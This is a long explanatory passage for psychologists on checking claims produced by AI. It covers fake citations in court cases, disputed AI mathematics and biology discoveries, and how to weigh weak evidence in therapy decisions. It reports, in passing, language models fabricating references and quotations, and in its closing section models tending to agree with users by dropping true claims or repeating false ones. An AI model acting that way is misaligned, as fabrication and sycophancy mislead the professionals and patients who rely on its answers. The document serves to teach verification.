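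In 2026, a federal court in Washington State went further and excluded an expert's report under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, because the hallucinated citations made the opinions inherently unreliable (NWSidebar, *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the citations came from two AI tools, which she claimed not to understand. The experts apparently hadn't checked them. An expert who signs a report can lose her credibility over a reference that someone else added, so she should check the version the lawyer returns as carefully as her own draft.

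Both courts' reasoning applies to experts in any field, so a psychologist who cites an invented clinical trial in a custody or injury case should expect the same treatment.

### What lawyers have to check

In the United States, lawyers who sign a court filing must first make an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". Provinzino reminded Ellison's lawyers that they can't delegate this duty. She accepted that they hadn't known about the false references and imposed no penalty, but she suggested that a reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output. *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, likewise advises lawyers to review their experts' reports carefully before submitting them.

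The leading English judgment covers two cases the High Court heard together in 2025, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee writes that the court stressed each lawyer's own responsibility and called for leadership, training and regulation across the profession. He says the basic discipline is that a legal authority, such as an earlier judgment, "must exist and it must say what you claim it says". These are the first and third of the five checks.

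A lawyer's argument can sometimes succeed despite a false citation, because the judge can read the real cases and decide whether the argument is right. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in an earlier draft, and that the lawyer had asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course, but still granted part of his request. Other courts have been stricter. Provinzino cites a Missouri court that dismissed an appeal because the brief contained several invented cases.

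When an expert testifies, the judge can't look up the answer in the law reports, and once she stops trusting the witness, the testimony has little value. The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), commenting on the Minnesota ruling in *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law*, warns that any uncaught errors will devastate an expert's credibility. He advises experts to use generative AI with special care or not at all.

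### How many cases there are

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known list of court decisions about hallucinated material. The list contained 116 cases when Willison (2025) looked on 25 May 2025, and about 1,600 in June 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology company, reports that it had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

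The list grew by roughly 120 cases a month in the first of these periods and roughly 150 a month in the second. The monthly rate is still rising, but far more slowly than the rise from 116 to 1,600 cases suggests. Some of the growth may come from more people submitting cases, since the database relies partly on the public.

The total is not a count of false citations in court. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He told Michigan Public (2025) that he suspects there are "many, many, many more", because courts and parties often prefer to avoid the embarrassment. The database also can't show how common the problem is, since nobody knows how many filings courts checked and found correct. (The audit of biomedical papers did have such a total, so it could give a rate.)

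Lee's separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). When the count was 38, he had traced 21 cases to people representing themselves and 10 to lawyers. Many of those responsible therefore had no legal training, and a psychologist can't conclude from these totals how often experts make the same mistake.

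### What an expert can document

Suppose the woman with nightmares after a car crash sues the other driver, and a court asks a psychologist to assess her. The psychologist's report will contain claims about PTSD and its treatment, and the psychologist may have to defend each of them under questioning a year later. The psychologist can keep a file while writing the report.

| What she keeps | What it lets her show | What it would have changed for Hancock |
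|---|---|---|
| A copy of every source | The work exists, and its details match the reference | Two references would have had no copy, and the third would have had different authors |
| The passage she relied on, with its page number | The source supports the claim as she worded it | He could have compared "may be" with "are" before signing |
| The date and place of each search | What was available then, and that she looked for retractions | Little, since his sources weren't out of date |
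| A record of her AI use, with the saved chat | Which words came from the model, and how she checked them | He wouldn't have had to reconstruct his prompts from memory |

The first two rows matter most. Disclosing AI use helps the court but doesn't make a reference correct. If Hancock had disclosed on 1 November that he had used GPT-4o, his opponents might have found the errors sooner, but his declaration would still have contained them.

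Disclosure rules also differ between courts. The opposing lawyers in Minnesota cited *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 decision by a county court in New York, under which lawyers have an "affirmative duty to disclose the use of artificial intelligence" in evidence they plan to submit. Provinzino didn't go that far, and didn't fault Hancock for using AI in his research. A newer rule in one southern US state, mentioned in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), covers accuracy rather than AI use. It requires verification in filings that the legal authorities in them exist and are accurately cited. The psychologist should ask the lawyer instructing her which rule applies and whether the other side could demand to see her chats. She should keep the patient's details out of the chats in any case.

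### Whether the checking costs more than AI saves

Looking up a reference takes about two minutes, so looking up ten takes twenty. Suppose a false reference would lead to twenty hours of explanations, corrections and meetings with lawyers for the psychologist. Checking the list then saves time on average if the other side has more than a one in sixty chance of finding at least one false reference (20 minutes out of 1,200). At the 14.5% fabrication rate of GPT-5.5 without web search, at least about one list in seven would contain a fabrication. Even if the other side caught only a quarter of those, checking would be worthwhile.

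Finding and reading the relevant passage takes longer. At ten minutes each, ten references need another hour and forty minutes, for a total of two hours. If the model saved her three hours of drafting, she is still an hour ahead. With twenty references, the checking takes four hours and she has lost one. (These times are guesses, and a difficult paper can take an hour by itself.)

That calculation somewhat overstates how much checking AI adds, because an expert who signs under penalty of perjury should have read her sources anyway. The extra checking is small if she chose the sources herself and used the model only for wording, and large if the model supplied sources she has never seen. Hancock knew the correct articles for both paragraphs and had written one of them. Looking up the two references would have taken about four minutes, or $40 at his hourly rate.

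## Claims said to be new: mathematics and an enzyme

An expert witness can replace an invented reference with a real one if somebody has published on the point. But a model's claim may go beyond anything in print. A literature search may find an earlier paper that makes the same claim or contradicts it. If it finds neither, the claim could be a discovery or a mistake, and the search can't show which.

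AI companies made several such claims about mathematics and biology between October 2025 and October 2026. These claims raised the questions of whether the results were true, whether they were new, and who had found them. Each question needs different evidence, though people easily confuse them.

| Question | Who can answer it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Mathematicians; in biology, laboratories | Checking the proof; running and repeating experiments |
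| Is it new? | Specialists in the topic | Searching the literature and asking who has unpublished work |
| Who found it? | The developer, and anyone who worked on it earlier | Prompts, logs and training records; dated drafts |

### "Open" problems that somebody had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed problems that are scattered across more than a thousand papers. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website, which lists 652 of its 1,217 problems as unsolved, according to Epoch AI.

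In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes the post, which Weil later deleted, and Bloom's reply that it was "a dramatic misrepresentation". As Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports, Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." GPT-5 had found such papers. (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* has Bloom writing "misinterpretation", a milder charge, so the quotation needs checking too.)

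The solutions were presumably correct, since mathematicians had published them, but they weren't new and GPT-5 hadn't worked them out. It was still useful, because it found papers that the list's maintainer had missed.

Later attempts also found that some problems listed as open had already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a project led by Google DeepMind that used the company's Gemini model to work through 700 conjectures Bloom listed as open. In January 2026 the team reported solutions to four problems and forgotten solutions to nine more.

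These numbers give a rough idea of how much a failed search proves. Nine of the 13 problems had old solutions. A search that catches four in five old solutions would find about seven of the nine. Of the six results that still looked new, about two would be old, so each would have only about a 70% chance of being new. The nine-in-13 ratio comes from a single project, and it should fall as people find the remaining old solutions and Bloom updates his list.

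Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price also learned to search harder. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 that they had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find earlier work. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to certify that the proof was logically sound. That is strong evidence that the solution is correct, but the evidence that it is new is weaker because someone could still find an older paper that solves the problem.

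The best case for novelty is the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and others soon improved the result and used related techniques on other problems. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so an earlier published counterexample would almost certainly have attracted attention.

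Few results get nine expert readers. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked and no human has read. Price also has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution. He says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the final result himself, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

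On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They cover 372 families of related results and came from a test with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

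Ordinary mathematical papers leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and those steps can contain mistakes. A proof written in Lean must include enough detail for a small program to check that every step follows from the definitions, the basic rules of mathematics and results already proved. If the program accepts the whole proof, the final statement follows from those starting points, whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. A bug in the program or an unnoticed extra assumption could still let an error through, though Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

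The guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Lean would accept a proof that every prime number between 24 and 28 is a perfect square, because there are no primes in that range and therefore no exceptions. The flaw is obvious here, but in a serious proof the impossible condition might be buried in a long definition. A mathematician who knows the field has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This usually takes far less reading than checking the proof, but the intended statement isn't always clear. Erdős worded some problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Psychologists face a similar difficulty in testing, where a computer can score a questionnaire without error even if the questionnaire measures the wrong trait.

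Lean can't show that a result is new, either. It would accept a correct proof of Problem 333 today, although Erdős settled the problem decades ago. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that independent mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

### What has happened to the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean should reject a step with the wrong sign, so these manuscripts presumably had no complete formal proof. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's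 later article credits outside experts.

That later article, from 29 November, still reports three withdrawals, or 0.4% of the manuscripts. The true error rate could be much higher, because experts have probably read only a small part of the collection closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which make up the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified.

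No one outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed the collection as a whole. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group said the batch contained solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the findings. The second account is more believable, since a small panel could hardly have checked 722 manuscripts by release day.

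It is also hard to tell how much of the work the model did by itself. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose their prompts, but OpenAI didn't publish them. Sutherland also wants to see the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, readers can't judge how often it succeeds, much as doctors couldn't judge antidepressants from the published trials alone.

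Even a complete set of prompts might not show where an idea came from. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. A Lean proof can't settle this dispute, because a proof can be valid even if it relies on somebody else's idea.

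### An enzyme system and an unpublished thesis

A similar dispute arose over Anthropic's 23 September announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Researchers at the company's new biology laboratory had told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and picked out 20 promising systems. One agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA next to the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

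Some parts of the claim are much easier to confirm than others. Biologists can look for the repeats in public databases. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, also reports that the row of repeats produces separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and another laboratory could repeat that measurement. But nobody has shown what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" but suggested that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results don't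 demonstrate gene editing.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where proof establishes a claim, with sciences that depend on experiment. To test what ART does, biologists could delete the repeats from some viruses and leave others intact. If the repeats help the virus infect bacteria, the altered viruses should do worse. They might also do worse because the deletion damaged a neighbouring gene, so the biologists would put the repeats back and see whether the virus recovers. Other laboratories would then repeat the work. Each test can rule out some other explanations, but no set of experiments can rule out all of them as a proof would.

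ART is only partly new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described one such enzyme in a giant virus, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that doesn't code for a protein. Anthropic claims that its contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them to a partner gene, and propose that all three belong to one family of systems.

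Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the finding matches his team's work, which they had been sharing with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA more than a year before the announcement. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART.

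Both statements can be true, because Mestre's manuscript was unpublished. Goel says the agent searched the literature, but no literature search could have found it. Asking specialists might have uncovered it. For a new claim about psychotherapy, the psychologist can also search trial registries, dissertations and conference programmes, where work often appears years before it does in a journal.

Mestre's dated drafts could show that he was first, but not whether Claude learned from him. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. The company says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and its biology team has no access to them. Yoon and colleagues point to session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the repeats. The transcripts support an independent discovery but can't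 rule out that something in the training data made Claude more likely to notice the repeats. An outside auditor could search the training data for passages from the drafts, but no one has publicly reported doing so.

This question also affects how strongly the two findings support each other. If Claude worked independently, two groups saw the same pattern, which makes a mistake in either analysis less likely. If it drew on Mestre's drafts, there is only one source, as there was for bixonimania. Mestre says both groups used data from the same 2022 experiment, so even two independent analyses would share that weakness.

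Anthropic's announcement, last modified on 28 October, still describes the system's function as unknown. No independent experiment or audit appears to have settled what ART does or whether Claude found it unaided.

### Testing a new claim in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers can state a prediction in advance, test it, and have others repeat the test, even though they can't prove their claims mathematically or remove a suspected cause as cleanly as a biologist can delete a piece of viral DNA.

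Suppose a model tells the psychologist that people with PTSD have fewer nightmares if they rehearse a new ending to the dream before each session of prolonged exposure. She finds trials of each technique but none of the two combined. The claim is then a hypothesis, even if it is worded confidently. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning patients to prolonged exposure with or without the rehearsal.

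They should preregister the trial, which means filing a dated public plan before they see any results. In the plan, they would state the main outcome, such as nightmares per week after three months, along with the number of patients and the analysis. Otherwise they could measure ten outcomes and report only the best one. Even if the rehearsal had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent outcomes would pass the usual 5% significance threshold (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

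A single positive trial isn't enough, even if the researchers follow their plan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new ideas are right, and trials detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time when there is none.

| | Right ideas that pass | Wrong ideas that pass | Chance that a passing idea is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preregistered trial | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| A second trial by another team | 64 | About 2 | 97% |
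| One trial with a 30% false positive rate | 80 | 270 | 23% |

The last row shows what could happen if researchers chose their outcome or analysis after seeing the data. The 97% figure also depends on the second trial being independent. If both teams used the same flawed questionnaire, they could make the same mistake.

Like Lean, preregistration can't ensure that researchers chose the right question. For example, a patient might have fewer nightmares and still be unable to drive. Two good trials could also take five years or more, so the psychologist will often have to decide about her patient before they finish.

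## What to do with a claim that cannot be verified

Until such trials finish, the psychologist has to work with an unverified claim. Her best response depends on why her search didn't settle it.

| Why she can't verify the claim | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No source turns up | A model cites a book chapter that no catalogue lists | Drop the reference; ask a specialist about the claim, and label it unverified if it stays in |
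| A source exists, but she can't open it | A trial report behind a paywall | Ask a librarian or the author for a copy; until then, claim no more than the abstract does |
| Sources conflict | Two studies of one therapy report success rates of 40% and 79% | Look for a difference that explains the gap; otherwise report both |
| The evidence covers other people | The trial was in adults, and the patient is 14 | Narrow the claim to the people studied, and say so when applying it to anyone else |
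| No study could settle it | "She drinks to avoid her memories" | Gather data from the patient, or present the claim as an interpretation |

She can also postpone the decision if waiting would do little harm. For example, she has no reason to decide on Monday if a librarian can get the trial report by Thursday and the next session is on Friday.

When sources conflict, she should first check that they are independent, since one may have copied its figure from the other. She may then see a possible reason for the difference, perhaps that one study had older patients. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt and Eachempati, 2025) gives criteria for judging such explanations. An explanation is more credible if it comes from a comparison within one trial, if a statistical test supports it, and if the reviewers named it in advance as one of a few possibilities. She should treat any explanation she thought of after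 seeing the results as a guess.

A diary can partly test a claim about one patient. If the woman with nightmares spends three weeks recording when the memories come and when she drinks, the psychologist can see whether she drinks more after memories than after arguments or on free evenings. But the diary can't show that she would never have drunk heavily without the crash, because nobody can observe her life without it. The psychologist can offer that claim only as an interpretation.

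### What a failed search proves

Suppose 80 of 100 references from a model are real, and the psychologist's search finds 95% of real works. It misses four of the 80 real ones and, correctly, finds none of the 20 fabricated ones. Of her 24 failed searches, only four concern a real work, so a reference she can't find has about a 17% chance of existing. In general, if *p* is the chance that the reference exists before the search and *s* is the chance that the search finds an existing work, then

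chance that it exists after a failed search = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*]

The result depends heavily on *s*. If she searches an index of journal articles for a book chapter, *s* might be 0.2, and finding nothing lowers the chance that the chapter exists only from 80% to 76%. She would learn much more by searching a library catalogue next than by repeating the first search.

The 17% applies to the reference, not the claim. A model can attach an invented reference to a true statement, so she has to search again, this time for any study of the claim. Say she gives the claim a 60% chance of being true. Few people have studied the topic, so she would find a supporting study only 30% of the time if the claim were true, and 5% if it were false. When she finds nothing, the probability drops only slightly, from 60% to about 53% (0.42/0.80).

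On a heavily researched topic, she might find support for a true claim 90% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the probability that the claim is true from 60% to about 14%. A failed search is therefore decent evidence against a claim about treating depression but very weak evidence against one about a rare disorder.

### Does online treatment work as well for adolescents?

In another made-up case, the parents of a 14-year-old girl with body dysmorphic disorder ask the psychologist about treatment. The nearest specialist has a long waiting list. The psychologist reads in a language model's output that internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works as well in adolescents as face-to-face treatment. CBT for this disorder mostly consists of facing feared situations without checking mirrors or covering up the supposed flaw. In the internet version, patients work through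 written sessions while a therapist answers their messages.

The citation in the model's answer is to a real *BMJ* trial, *Therapist guided internet based cognitive behavioural therapy for body dysmorphic disorder* (Enander, Andersson and colleagues, 2016). The researchers randomly assigned 94 people to an online CBT programme called BDD-NET or to online supportive therapy, in which a therapist wrote encouraging messages. On a symptom scale from 0 to 48, the CBT group ended up 7.1 points better than the supportive therapy group. At follow-up, 56% of the CBT group had responded (their symptoms had fallen by at least 30%), compared with 13% of the supportive therapy group.

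*Therapist guided internet based cognitive behavioural therapy for body dysmorphic disorder* doesn't support the model's claim, because every participant in the trial was at least 18 and none had face-to-face treatment. A search filter might not reveal the age problem, since PubMed indexes the paper under "Adolescent", presumably because that label includes 18-year-olds.

The model may have taken the claim of equal benefit from the article itself. Enander and colleagues write that the programme's effects are comparable with those of face-to-face CBT, citing their own pilot study. But *Therapist-guided, Internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy for body dysmorphic disorder (BDD-NET)* (Enander, Ivanov and colleagues, 2014), the pilot they cite, was uncontrolled, so it had no face-to-face group either. A model could summarise the *BMJ* article accurately and still pass on an unsupported claim.

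The psychologist then finds three small studies of remote treatment for younger patients. *Therapist-guided, Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for adolescents with body dysmorphic disorder* (Rautio, Andrén and colleagues, 2023) tested an online programme in Sweden. *Efficacy of an internet-based, therapist-guided cognitive behavioral therapy intervention for adolescents* (Schmidt, Schoenenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested another in German-speaking countries. *Developmentally Tailored Telehealth-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Adolescents with Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Lavell, Oar and Rapee, 2026) tested treatment by therapists over video call. This paper also summarises the only published randomised trial of face-to-face CBT for adolescents with the disorder, which is in the last row.

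| Study | Participants | Compared with | Responded | Completed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rautio and colleagues, online | 19, aged 12–17 | No other group | 14 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Schmidt and colleagues, online | 45, aged 16–21 | Online supportive therapy | 66.7%, against 26.7% | 13 of 29 |
| Lavell and colleagues, video | 16, aged 12–16 | Each patient's symptoms before treatment | 6 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
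| Face-to-face trial | 30, aged 12–18 | Written information and weekly phone calls | 6 of 15, against 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The trial by Schmidt and colleagues looks stronger in its abstract than in the full text. The abstract describes a randomised trial of 45 people aged 15 to 21, but the youngest was 16 and the median age was 20. Recruitment was slow and many people left the CBT group, so the team stopped randomising after 28 people and assigned the last 17 straight to CBT.

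The abstract also leaves out that 16 of the 29 people in the CBT group didn't finish, and the response rates cover only people the team assessed afterwards. The percentages imply about eight responders in the CBT group and four in the other. If everyone without a final assessment counts as a non-responder, the rates are 28% and 25%, and CBT's advantage almost disappears. That assumption is harsh, since some who left may have improved. Online CBT still looks better on remission, which about eight people reached in that group and none in the other. It also looks better in the main analysis, which included the available data from people who left.

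The response rates in the table can't show which format works better. Rautio's 74% is higher than the 40% in the face-to-face trial, but Rautio's patients had milder and less complex problems, and about a third of them had extra treatment before the three-month assessment. Schmidt and colleagues also mention a study of 96 young people in specialist clinics, in which 79% responded to face-to-face CBT. Online treatment looks much better or slightly worse depending on which face-to-face study she compares it with.

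To test whether online treatment works as well as face-to-face treatment, researchers would have to assign many adolescents to one format or the other. Enander and colleagues calculated that they needed 39 people per group to detect a 4-point difference. With the same assumptions, a trial would need about 153 per group to show that online treatment is at most 2 points worse, if the two are equally effective.

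The newest evidence doesn't fill this gap. *Efficacy and cost-effectiveness of Internet-delivered cognitive-behavior therapy for children and adolescents* (Fernández de la Cruz, Birovecz and colleagues), a protocol published on 31 August 2026, describes a trial of 154 people aged 12 to 17 that compares online CBT with online relaxation training. The trial was still recruiting. Its result should show whether CBT's specific techniques matter, but not whether a patient loses anything by not seeing a therapist in person.

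Equal benefit is still plausible. Schmidt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found similar effects for online and face-to-face CBT, though it covered other disorders. The psychologist can therefore keep a narrower claim:

> Therapist-guided online CBT may reduce symptoms of body dysmorphic disorder in adolescents. No trial seems to have tested whether it works as well as face-to-face treatment.

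She could tell the family: "An online programme with a therapist's support may help. The studies of people your daughter's age are small, and many of them stopped early. Nobody has compared it properly with seeing a therapist in person, so I can't promise it's as good. We could start her online and keep her place on the waiting list."

Before she says this, she should check that the girl can use one of the tested programmes. The two for adolescents were in Swedish and German, and an untested app labelled CBT may differ from them considerably. Treatment by video call may be easier to arrange, though nearly half of Lavell's patients stopped early.

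The family also needs a safety plan. Two of Rautio's 19 participants attempted suicide during the study, one of them within the first few months. Nothing shows that the programme caused these attempts, and two patients attempted suicide after face-to-face CBT as well. But Rautio's therapist spent only about eight minutes a week on each family, so someone else has to monitor the girl closely.

The psychologist should also agree on a date for reviewing progress. In Rautio's study, the average score on an appearance anxiety questionnaire fell from 27.9 to 22.9 by week six and 15.7 by week nine. Only 12 participants answered in week nine, so the drop may look larger than it was, but giving up at week six could be premature. If her mood worsens or she shows any sign of suicide risk, the psychologist should act at once.

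### Acting openly on weak evidence

The family has to choose a treatment even though the evidence is weak. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the standard system for rating evidence, helps with such decisions because it rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other treatment studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in the studies, imprecise results, unexplained conflicts between studies, a poor match between the evidence and the question, or signs of unpublished results. The definitions below follow *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, and the wording follows *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*. Both are reviews that use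 this system.

| Certainty | What it means | How to word it |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "Reduces symptoms" |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | "Probably reduces symptoms" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "May reduce symptoms" |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | "The effect on symptoms is very uncertain" |

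The model's claim raises two questions, and the certainty of the evidence differs between them. The first is whether online CBT helps adolescents more than supportive messages do. Evidence from the trial by Schmidt and colleagues starts at high certainty, drops one level for the halted randomisation and the dropouts, and drops another for the trial's small size. The resulting certainty is low, which is why the narrower claim uses "may". The second question is whether online CBT works as well as face-to-face treatment. The certainty there is very low because the only comparison available is between separate studies of different patients.

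The adult trial is larger and better, and the psychologist can use it as indirect evidence. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) write in *Core GRADE 5* that a modest difference in age usually isn't a reason to lower the certainty rating, because treatments seldom have truly different relative effects in different age groups. They advise reviewers to consider lowering it, however, when they deliberately turn to adults because the evidence on children is poor. This disorder also calls for caution because adolescents tend to be more convinced than adults that their flaw is real. Lowering the rating by one level seems right, which would still leave the adult evidence at moderate certainty if it started at high.

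Guyatt and colleagues also criticise panels that conclude there is "no evidence" for a treatment in children when they could have used evidence from adults. They argue that basing a decision on even very low-certainty evidence is better than basing it on none. But they warn that indirect evidence can badly mislead, as it did when doctors adopted hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin for covid-19.

A recommendation also depends on harms, costs and what the patient wants. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) distinguishes strong recommendations, for treatments whose benefits clearly outweigh their harms, from conditional ones, where the balance is less clear. Under its guidance, low certainty should lead to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies* lists examples of these circumstances, including a clear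 benefit at minimal risk and the lack of a safe alternative.

Because the recommendation is conditional, the girl's family can choose according to their preferences. One family may accept the uncertainty to avoid a long wait, while another would rather travel to see a therapist. Either choice is reasonable if the family knows how weak the evidence is.

GRADE was made for panels that review all the evidence on a question, and even trained reviewers can disagree about a rating. A rating that a psychologist makes after an afternoon's reading is rougher, so she should use a panel's rating if one exists. Rating the evidence herself is useful mainly because she has to write down why she says "may" rather than "does".

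### How far to search

The psychologist can't spend an afternoon on every claim. How long she searches should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, whether she could undo it, and what would be lost by waiting. She can stop when another hour is unlikely to change her decision, or when the delay would do more harm than the likely mistake. If she has to stop early on a claim that would be dangerous to get wrong, she should choose the safest established option instead of acting on the claim.

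| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's claim | Writing down tomorrow's tasks at bedtime helps people fall asleep | A patient who has taken diazepam daily for six years can stop within a week |
| Harm if it is wrong | A few wasted minutes | Severe withdrawal, possibly with seizures |
| Can she undo it? | Yes, the patient can stop at any time | Not reliably |
| Cost of waiting | Small | Small, if the patient stays on the current dose |
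| How far to search | Five minutes, then try it | Current guideline and the prescriber's decision, however long that takes |

If a five-minute search turns up nothing about the bedtime list, the psychologist can still suggest it, as long as she tells the patient that it's just an idea. But if a quick search turns up nothing about the model's advice on diazepam, the patient shouldn't change the dose until the prescriber has decided.

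The guideline also shows how firm each recommendation is. *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, which covers diazepam and similar drugs, uses "clinicians should" for strong recommendations and "clinicians can consider" for conditional ones. It labels recommendations that rest on the panel's agreement "Clinical Consensus". A model's summary could easily change "can consider" to "should", so the psychologist or prescriber has to read the original.

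Waiting to verify a claim can be more dangerous than acting without it. If a patient may attempt suicide tonight, the psychologist should follow her usual emergency procedure and look up the model's claim about a new risk questionnaire tomorrow.

The question about the girl falls between these examples. She could lose months to a poor choice, but she can switch treatments, and a few days' delay does little harm. An afternoon's search and an email to a specialist seem about right.

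### Asking the model again, or a second model

When a search finds nothing, asking the model whether it is sure adds no evidence. Models tend to agree with users, so the model may withdraw a true claim if the user sounds doubtful or repeat a false one if the user sounds hopeful.

Asking in a new session, or asking a different model, is a somewhat better test. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. If asked for someone's birthday, two wrong models will almost never give the same date, so a date they agree on is almost certainly right. If asked whether online treatment works as well as face-to-face treatment, they have only two possible answers, so two wrong models always agree. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so a shared answer is right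 about 84% of the time (49/58).

The 84% figure is probably too high, because models trained on much the same text don't make mistakes independently. Both may have learned from the sentence in the *BMJ* article about comparable effects. If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement provides no extra evidence, and the shared answer is still right only 70% of the time.

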